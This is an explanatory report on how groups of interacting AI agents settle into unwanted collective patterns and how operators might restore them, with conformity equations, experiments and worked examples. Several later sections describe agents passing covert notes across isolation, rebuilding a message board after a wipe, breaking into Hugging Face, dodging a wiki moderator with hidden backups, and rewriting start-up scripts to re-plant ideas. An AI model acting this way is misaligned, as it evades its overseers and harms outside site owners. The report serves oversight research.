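A large group settles where its agents' choices reproduce the balance they see, which means m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is 1 or less, only one balance satisfies this. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, three do: two stable states and the threshold between them. A stronger bias brings the threshold closer to the disfavoured state, until both vanish. At that point the curve just touches the line it used to cross, which happens at a distance of √(1 − 1/β) from an even split. Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck:

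h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group has two stable states if β is above 1 and the size of h is below h_c. The table gives some values, with the share of agents that would pick the favoured opinion if they saw an even split.

| Conformity strength β | Largest bias h_c | Agents picking the favoured opinion from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
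| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

At β = 3, a group can get stuck on an opinion that fewer than one agent in ten would choose when the others are evenly divided. Testing agents one at a time would give little warning of this.

More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini (also called ChatGPT in the paper). To check the formula, the team took 20 random pairs for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with about 95 per cent of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The boundary separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one.

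Tests with 20 to 500 agents suggest that larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck as smaller ones. As the group grew, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, and bias tended to weaken. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large in only one of the three families compared.

### Thirty-five agents that came and went

The team also added committed agents, which hold one position whatever the others do. They correspond to the driver in a lake. When 35 of them joined 50 ordinary agents and supported biological sex classification, the ordinary agents adopted that opinion. The ordinary agents kept it after all the committed agents left, so removing the driver completely did not restore their original opinion.

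The group had only one stable state on energy. Even after 225 committed agents had outnumbered the ordinary agents by more than four to one, the group returned to its original opinion once they left. A manager who saw only the period of outside pressure could not have told the two cases apart.

The equation needs one change to include committed agents:

M = {tanh[β(M + h)] + zs}/(1 + z)

M is the balance of opinion across everyone, z is the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, and s is +1 if the committed agents support A or −1 if they support B. Above a critical value of z, the state they oppose disappears. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 committed agents are enough to push 50 ordinary ones off their favoured opinion. The group then keeps the other opinion after the committed agents leave, because h is below the limit of 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases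 committed agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the group are enough.

The experiment tested these predictions by changing the committed agents in small steps, from 30 supporting one opinion to 30 supporting the other, and back again. With the gender question and Gemma 3 27B, the group switched opinion at a different point on the way out than on the way back. With no committed agents, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it before. One half of this cycle amounts to a restoration, because the group began with the disfavoured opinion, opposing agents moved it to the favoured one, and it stayed there after their number fell to zero.

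The measured gap may be somewhat too wide, because the team waited only 50 steps after each change before measuring. If a step means one agent's reply, as it does elsewhere in the study, more than a third of the agents would not have replied even once by then. Part of the gap could then be lag, as in the lake example earlier. Lag cannot explain why the runs that began on the disfavoured opinion with no committed agents stayed on it.

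### What a list of opinions leaves out

These experiments measured stated opinions, not harmful acts. An agent loses nothing by naming an opinion, but it might resist a majority that wanted it to delete a file or mislead a customer. "Misaligned" here means only that a group settled against its own bias. The pairs include tea and coffee, where neither outcome matters, and a group that settled on a harmful opinion its agents already favoured would count as aligned.

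The agents in these experiments had no memory, whereas most deployed agents keep some record of their work. Memory could help an agent keep its original position, or it could act as a legacy store that sustains the bad pattern after the other agents have changed. The agents also all saw one another. In a network where each agent sees only a few others, one part could recover before the rest, as one bay of a lake can.

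The team turned off or minimised extended reasoning in the models that offered it, so agents that think before answering may conform more or less than those tested. Five versions of the prompt produced the same S-shaped curve but slightly different values of β and h, so a pair near the boundary could have two stable states under one wording and only one under another. An operator therefore has to measure both values with the prompts the agents actually receive.

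### How many committed agents it takes

Agents with a short memory can also settle into lasting patterns. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), randomly paired agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent had a memory of its last few rounds but no information that it belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on one letter, although no letter earned more points than another.

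The team then added agents that always used a letter other than the established one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Groups using Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker of two conventions even without any such agents. Ashery and colleagues attribute these differences to the size and depth of each convention's basin of attraction.

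Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, mapped these critical shares for many pairs of conventions, using equations for large groups built from the choices of four language models. In one DeepSeek group, a committed share of 3 per cent could move everyone from one convention to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. Undoing a problem may therefore take more agents than caused it, though sometimes far fewer will do.

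An indirect route can require fewer committed agents. In a Qwen group, replacing one convention directly required 17 per cent of the agents to be committed, but 14 per cent was enough if the committed agents briefly promoted a third convention and then switched to the target. If they switched too late, the whole group settled on the third convention. Such opportunities were uncommon, and fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one full intermediate convention reduced the total committed share.

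Committed agents could often leave before the group had finished changing. But in 3 to 13 per cent of cases, leaving too early let an unintended third convention take over. Flint and colleagues suggest that operators could use an intermediate convention to guide a group out of a bad state, but they did not test this.

### Raising a bonus or lowering a rival incentive

The agents in these studies had no reward for choosing one option over another. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes an experiment with two competing rewards. Twenty agents using Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions (0 to 15). Agents earned a control bonus, γ, for choosing the target, position 0. A rival incentive of strength g was zero at position 0 and rose to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also earned a small reward for choosing the same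 position as their neighbours.

Qian tested three values of each reward and ran every combination eight times, for 72 runs in all. Each run lasted 18 rounds, and only the last 12 counted. The table shows how far from the target the agents ended up on average.

| Control bonus γ | Rival peak 3.0 | Rival peak 8.4 | Rival peak 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
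| 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

The original aim was to test an equation in which misalignment changes smoothly with the two rewards, but this was impossible because the agents nearly always gathered in one place instead of staying spread out. When the bonus exceeded the rival peak, all 20 agents were on the target in every measured round. When the bonus was smaller, most groups settled at or near the peak. Qian places the switch between these outcomes at γ = 12g, where the two payouts are equal. The data are consistent with this but do not locate the switch precisely, because no run had a bonus between about 0.77 and 2 times the rival peak.

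The better evidence that a group can get trapped comes from the three combinations in which the bonus was 67 to 75 per cent of the rival peak. In each, one run ended almost exactly on the target while most of the others ended near the peak. A sudden step is not enough to show trapping, because agents that simply read the payouts and chose the largest would produce the same table.

Qian attributes this to chance early in the run. But in all three combinations, the run that reached the target had the same random seed, the number that fixes the random parts of the set-up. That suggests the starting arrangement also mattered, as it would if there were two basins of attraction.

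Another comparison started from a bonus of 6 and a rival strength of 0.7, where seven of the eight runs had ended near the peak. Raising the bonus by 0.5 did not help, but lowering the rival strength by 0.5 brought all eight runs to the target.

The two changes differed too much in size to show that removing a bad incentive works better than adding a good one. The first raised the bonus by 0.5, from 6 to 6.5, which left it below the rival peak of 8.4. The second cut the rival peak by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4. If the step is where Qian places it, raising the bonus by slightly more than 2.4 should also have worked, but nobody tested that. Qian labels the finding exploratory because the pre-registered rule for judging it could not give a result.

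The greater weakness for restoration is that no group that had settled under one set of rewards was then tested under another. The runs show which state forms under given rewards, but not whether a group already gathered at the rival peak would leave it. A lake study would have the same gap if it only compared lakes that had always had a low nutrient inflow with lakes that had always had a high one. Continuing the settled groups under new rewards would be a cheap next step, since the model fees for the entire study were $138.76.

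### Changing the agents' values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, come closer to measuring the effect of changing the feedbacks. They simulated communities in which 25 GPT-4o agents worked in three shared factories. The agents could share resources, send messages or attack one another, and they died if they ran out of resources. Some communities kept a large population and others collapsed.

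The team used prompt instructions to strengthen or weaken particular values, then estimated how far the healthy population was from the threshold for collapse. Without these instructions, the distance was 19.0 agents. Weakening benevolence cut it to 5.4, so a much smaller loss could cause a collapse. Weakening attachment to tradition raised it to 21.4.

Intuition was a poor guide to which changes would help. Weakening the desire for power reduced the distance to 11.2, even though it sounds like a safety measure. Strengthening that desire didn't help either, because it kept the population low.

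These distances come from curves fitted to a limited number of runs in a deliberately harsh environment. The result shows that instructions can widen or narrow the healthy basin. But the agents had their assigned values from the first day, so the result does not show whether changing the instructions midway could rescue a community that had begun to collapse.

### Giving someone responsibility for safety

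In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a team of AI agents neglects a safety problem that a single agent would have fixed. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

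A single agent usually caught more cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two Opus models, and 5 or less for the other two models. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all the models, but fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for testing, finding and fixing problems.

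Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The specification did not have this effect, but it seems to have made individual agents more cautious, which may explain why the combination worked best.

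In a second task, recommending news articles, the combination was also the most reliable, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Neglect explained less of the difference there. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped teams using Opus 4.1.

All the models came from Anthropic. Every team had its structure from the start, so Srinivasan and colleagues show how to prevent neglect but not how to reverse it. They also did not test whether neglect is a stable state. If it is only how agents respond to narrow assignments, appointing a safety lead later might work as well as appointing one at the start. But if the team has already built its work around a harmful design, the existing code could act as a legacy store that the new lead would have to clear out.

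### Recovery after a disturbance

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared how groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents cope with disruption. Players picked apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained, and a tree disappeared for good once someone took its last apple. An overharvesting program was present throughout, and the researchers removed apples at random one to three times per game.

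Human groups maintained their shared resources better than the AI groups in these games. Messaging helped the AI agents, but they still fell short of people and did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe. The AI agents tended to take the last apples on a tree, which people seem to have spared. The study does not show how either kind of group recovers once the pressure ends, because the overharvesting program was never removed and the score combines resistance to damage with recovery from it.

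*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents with similar levels of cooperation responded differently to disruption, because their cooperation depended on different mixtures of shared expectations, adaptation and choice of partners. An operator who sees only that agents cooperate would not know which of these to protect or repair.

There is less direct evidence on how to correct a group that has gone wrong. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes self-correction, in which an affected agent stops its own unsafe course of action, but does not measure how often this happens. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) lists changes to training or default instructions that might shift a population towards cooperation, but leaves testing them to future work.

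*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) reports results for teams of three agents that first answered a question independently, after which a controller acting as leader could reopen the discussion. In one combination of model and task, teams started with the wrong answer in 172 cases and ended with the right one in 49 of them (28.5 per cent). They also went from right to wrong in 23 cases, or 18 per cent of those that started right, so the net gain was 26 correct answers. These teams had only just formed a majority, so a group that has held a bad pattern for a long time may be harder to change.

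## Choosing a way out for a degraded AI agent population

A degraded agent population is a group of interacting AI agents that has settled into a collective pattern its operators or users do not want. No published study appears to have compared the three ways out in such a group taken from real use. Advice on which to try first is therefore inferred from small experiments, lakes and rangelands, and a few incidents in 2026.

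### What each strategy means for agents

| Strategy | Actions | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | restart agents, clear their memories, replace some of them, add committed agents for a time | the rewards, and the way agents influence one another |
| Driver removal | change the reward, task or customer demand that pays for the bad pattern | old files, memories and trained habits |
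| Changing the feedbacks | show agents less of the majority, mix different models, change who reviews whom | the rewards, and any store from the bad period |

Adding committed agents counts as a shock here because they leave once the group has crossed the threshold.

A change in reward may have to be large to have any effect. Qian concludes that interventions on groups like those in the two-reward experiment either switch the whole pattern or have no measurable effect. An operator who raises a safety bonus slightly and sees no change has learned little about what a larger increase would do.

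### A worked example

Suppose a large group follows the conformity equation of De Marzo and colleagues with β = 2 and h = 0.1, where a positive h favours the good opinion. The group settles where m = tanh[2(m + 0.1)], with m the average opinion on a scale from −1 (all bad) to 1 (all good). In the bad state, m = −0.93 and 3.5 per cent of agents hold the good opinion. In the good state, m = 0.973 and 98.7 per cent do. The threshold between the two states is at m = −0.203, where 39.9 per cent of agents hold the good opinion.

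If an operator resets a share f of the agents to random positions, half of them land on the good side. The group crosses the threshold if

0.035(1 − f) + 0.5f > 0.399

which means that f must exceed 0.78. The table gives the smallest effective size of this and other measures, each used alone. All the figures are calculations from the equation, not measurements on real agents.

| Measure | Smallest size that works |
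|---|---|
| Reset agents to random positions | 78% of agents |
| Reset agents to what they choose when shown an even split | 65% of agents |
| Reset agents to the good position | 38% of agents |
| Add committed agents until the group crosses | 11 per 100 ordinary agents |
| Weaken conformity | β below 1.37 |
| Strengthen the bias towards the good side | h above 0.27 |
| Swap in a model with the same β but h = 0.5 | 30% of agents |
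| Show each agent only a few random peers | three peers or fewer |

Clearing memories would do nothing in this model, because the agents have none. The bad pattern exists only in the positions that agents show one another. A restarted agent that sees a group in the bad state has a 96.5 per cent chance of joining the majority.

The speed of a reset matters as well as its size. If an operator resets a few agents at a time and returns them to the group immediately, the majority converts them back. A rolling restart to random positions fails, however long it continues, unless it resets at least 35% of the agents each round, where a round is the time in which each agent replies once on average. If the reset agents start on the good side, the minimum is 11%.

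Eleven committed agents per 100 is just above the critical number, 10.9, so the group would need about 90 rounds to cross the threshold. With 12 it would need 18 rounds, with 15 about seven and with 20 about four. As with cuts in a lake's nutrient inflow, going slightly further past the critical point makes the change much faster. Chance would make these times vary in a group of only 100.

Weakening conformity also weakens the good state. At β = 1.37 only 93 per cent of agents hold the good opinion, and at β = 1 only 81 per cent. The operator can restore the old conformity once the group is past the threshold. Showing each agent three randomly chosen peers weakens the good state less. About 24 rounds pass before the group crosses to the good side, where 98 per cent of agents end up. These estimates assume that agents respond to a list of three as they do to a long list with the same proportions,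 but De Marzo and colleagues tested no group smaller than 20.

It may take less work to ask every agent once without showing it the majority, then show everyone the result. If hiding the majority has the same effect as an even split, 60 per cent will choose the good side, well above the threshold. This inference is untested, but one round of questions would test it.

Partial measures help here, as they do in lakes. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the group stuck, with only 6 per cent on the good side. But it lowers the random reset needed from 78 to 51 per cent, and the number of committed agents needed from 11 per 100 to about four.

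### Why a restarted group can slip back

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a shock whose effect did not last. In May and June, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that distributes software packages. The service crashed on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board made of directory names. They later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

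The wipe had left the driver in place. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, so they kept looking for help.

The wipe probably left a legacy store in place too. Unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If the habit was in the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), rebuilding a server could not remove it.

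The case is less informative about deliberate clean-ups. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reported from a conference talk that OpenAI had found the messages and cut them off on purpose. But OpenAI later wrote that the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the outage did not know what the board was. The episode also does not prove that there were two stable states, because with the same tasks and the same model, the bad pattern may have been the only stable one.

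Files can also carry a pattern through a restart. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each session. Some ideas still spread along chains of ten agents, because each agent wrote the idea into files it would read at its next start. In a separate test of teams of six coding agents, some agents altered a start-up script to make the idea return.

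An old transcript may be enough to bring back harmful behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave models a constructed work history that stopped just before a harmful action and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, the models took the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks. An operator who restores a saved copy of a group of agents, including its transcripts, could therefore restore the problem too.

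Wu and colleagues also checked whether test runs were isolated from one another. In one widely used set-up, two containers (software environments meant to be isolated) could exchange data under the default settings. Turning off the receiver's network access stopped the exchange.

### Where the comparison with a lake breaks down

These stores resemble the phosphorus in lake mud, but a closer parallel is the retry storm in software. A brief overload slows a server, its clients resend their requests, and the repeated requests keep it overloaded. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the load returned to normal after 400 seconds, but the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds later. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to feedback loops between components that each work correctly, much as conformity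 can trap agents that behave well alone.

Agents are in some ways easier to manage than a lake. An operator can test measures on copies, and can pause the group, restore an earlier version or change a reward in minutes. Removing the driver can therefore be faster than it was at Lake Veluwe, so there is less reason to use a shock just to save time. The slow parts are retraining a model that has learned the bad pattern and persuading customers to stop paying for it.

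Copies of the population used for trials should be as large as the population itself. Flint and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention changes with group size and levels off only above a certain size. A trial on 20 agents may therefore mislead an operator who runs 2,000.

In other ways agents are harder to manage than a lake, because they can adapt to the intervention. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives a timeline of agents using DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. A moderator cleaned up their posts on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backups with names starting in ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but briefly returned on another topic on 1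 July.

Somebody restoring a lake usually knows who controls the inflow, but the operator of an agent group may not know every place where the group keeps its notes, and some of those places may belong to other people. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. The owners of several sites did not reply to messages from Reuters.

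### One operator

An operator who controls every agent should pause the group first. This stops the harm only while the pause lasts, because agents that resume from the same point will resume the same pattern. But it gives the operator time to save a copy of the group for experiments and to find out when the pattern began.

Any version the operator restores has to be older than that date. The first note on OpenAI's message board dates from 12 May. An internal team saw such activity in late May, more than a month before the rebuild. A backup from June would already have had the problem.

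The next step is to change the driver, since this is usually quick and a restart may be wasted if the driver stays the same. For OpenAI's agents, this would mean withdrawing the impossible tasks or rewarding agents for stopping. OpenAI reports that it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The operator should then clear what the agents have stored, including memories, shared files, old transcripts and stolen passwords. If the habit is in the model's weights, the operator may need to return to an earlier version of the model. The operator should also keep logs from the bad period out of the training data, except as examples of what to avoid.

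The operator should change the feedbacks before the agents interact again. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions almost stopped it from adopting them. They tested the warning on unaffected agents, so it suits a clean restart better than a group that is already affected. They also found that the ideas spread less when the first affected agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

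Such changes can take little effort. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. Using the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT reduced that tendency by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

The last step is to restart all the agents together, on the good side of the threshold if possible. This order of steps is an inference, but a single operator can test it on copies of the agents. One set of copies gets only the restart, another the restart and new rewards, another the restart and new feedbacks, and another all three. Each set needs several runs, because chance can decide which state a group near its threshold ends up in.

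### A marketplace with many operators

No single operator can restart every agent on a shared platform. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but that security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners. One researcher said that his agent had registered a million of the accounts.

Counting agents is a poor way to estimate how many committed agents a platform would need. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts a lot can have the effect of a much larger one. The platform should measure what share of the material agents read comes from committed agents.

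The platform should start with the driver, which on a marketplace means fees, rankings and payouts. Changing these affects every agent without the owners' cooperation. The platform can then change the feedbacks by changing what it displays, for example by showing each agent a few random peers instead of the most popular posts.

Adding committed agents is an option to try later. Attackers can use the same method, so a platform that adds its own should disclose it. Otherwise, owners will have reason to distrust everything their agents read. The platform also has to choose the replacement pattern carefully. In a DeepSeek group studied by Flint and colleagues, one convention could not replace another however many committed agents promoted it, while the reverse change happened without any committed agents.

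A platform can deliver a shock to all its users' agents. Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook temporarily went offline and reset every agent's access key after researchers found a security hole. Moltbook did this to repair a breach, but a platform could use the same power to keep agents out until their owners had cleaned and updated them.

A key reset alone would be a weak shock, because it does not change the memory files on the owners' computers. Agents may also move elsewhere, as the wiki cases suggest. Readmission should therefore depend on a test of how the agent behaves when it sees the old majority.

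### A population that people cannot switch off

When agents schedule hospital staff or route payments, other services fail if they stop. The safest first step is to change the feedbacks while the agents keep working, for example by bringing in new reviewers, adding a warning to the agents' instructions or letting agents see less of what their peers do. Operators can also block the most harmful actions. They should then reduce the driver in steps, because the reward that sustains the bad pattern may also keep the service running.

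Reducing the workload may help too. Engineers often end retry storms by load shedding, which means dropping some requests so that the server can catch up. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that load shedding was used in more than 55 per cent of documented recoveries from this type of failure, and notes that someone outside the trapped system has to start it. An equivalent for agents would be suspending the least important tasks, which would reduce messages between agents and free people to check the remaining work.

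Replacing only a few prominent agents is less promising. In an experiment in *Behavior is Not Enough*, researchers replaced the best-connected members of a cooperating group with hostile agents, and the group's cooperation still recovered. A harmful pattern of behavior might also survive the loss of a group's leading members.

The worked example also gives a reason to avoid a slow rolling restart inside the old group. Operators could instead build a clean group separately, move work to it gradually and keep the two groups from communicating. With the values used above, they could merge the groups once the clean one made up at least 38 per cent of the total. Running both groups for a while costs more, but it keeps the service available throughout.

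If resources allow only some parts of the population to be treated, it matters which parts. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) develops a method for placing limited interventions in systems such as drylands, including ways to halt a spreading area in the bad state when it is too late to prevent it. Nobody seems to have applied the method to agents, and doing so would require a reliable map of which agents influence which.

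### When human skill has declined too

People may be unable to switch off a population because they can no longer do its work themselves. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how this could become a second trap:

dz/dt = ηs zᵞ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and s is how much they still investigate and experiment for themselves. Skill grows with practice at a rate set by η and decays without it at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which makes skill harder to rebuild when little is left, for example because experienced mentors have gone.

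Battu's illustration uses γ = 2, η = 4 and ρ = 1, with s = 0.85 when people work without AI. These values give two stable states, one with no skill and one at z = 0.95, with a threshold between them at z = 0.046. AI that supplies finished answers lowers s, and below s = 0.5 the skilled state disappears. If skill falls below 0.046 before people stop using the AI, skill keeps falling after they stop.

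Retraining is harder with a partial return to manual work than with a full one. At s = 0.55, the threshold is about 0.29, so a training programme would have to rebuild six times as much skill as with a full return before that skill could sustain itself.

None of these values comes from data. The trap also depends on the assumption about γ, because if γ were below 1, skill would return smoothly once people resumed practice. In the same model, AI that prompts people to test more ideas raises their skill. The result is a reason to check whether people have lost skill, but it isn't evidence that they have.

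Checking whether people have lost skill requires testing them on unfamiliar problems without AI, because routine output can stay high while skill declines. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected practice time and having people make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's answer.

If both traps are present, fixing the agents will not bring back the skill, so retraining should probably start early, alongside the first changes to the agents' feedbacks. Once people can run the essential part of the service by hand, even for a few days, they can pause the agents and follow the faster order for a single operator.

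### Signs of relapse

The share of agents behaving well is a poor early warning that the bad state could return. Suppose an operator gets the group in the worked example out of the bad state by lowering β to 1.3, and a model update later raises β to 1.5. The bad state is then possible again, even though the share of agents behaving well rises from 92 to 95 per cent. Operators should therefore measure β and h again whenever the model, the instructions or the size of the group changes.

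Slower recovery from small disturbances is a better sign. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the correlation between successive deviations from the usual population, which was 0.985 in simulated communities close to collapse and 0.958 in ones further away. At those values, a disturbance shrinks by half in about 46 steps close to collapse and 16 steps further away. An operator can measure recovery in a copy of the agent population by switching a few agents to the bad side and timing their return.

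Other signs specific to agents include unexpected writing to shared services, backup copies nobody asked for, and phrases from the bad period in new memory files. Searching for the old wording is not enough, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some ideas that lost their original content as they passed between agents still spread just as well. It is safer to look for the behaviour, such as agents leaving instructions for other agents.

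A single reappearance of the pattern matters less than whether it spreads. If an affected agent passes the pattern to one in five of the agents it contacts, the pattern will tend to grow only when each affected agent contacts more than five others. Measuring both the number of contacts and the share that take up the pattern shows whether to cut contacts or make agents more resistant.

Someone also has to act on the signs. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and a different team handled the outage in July. The company now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

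As in a lake, the time needed to confirm a recovery depends on the slowest-changing store. For agents, that store is probably the training data, so monitoring should continue at least until the next model trained on the group's logs has been in use for a while. A week is probably too short, even though agent groups go through many rounds in a day.
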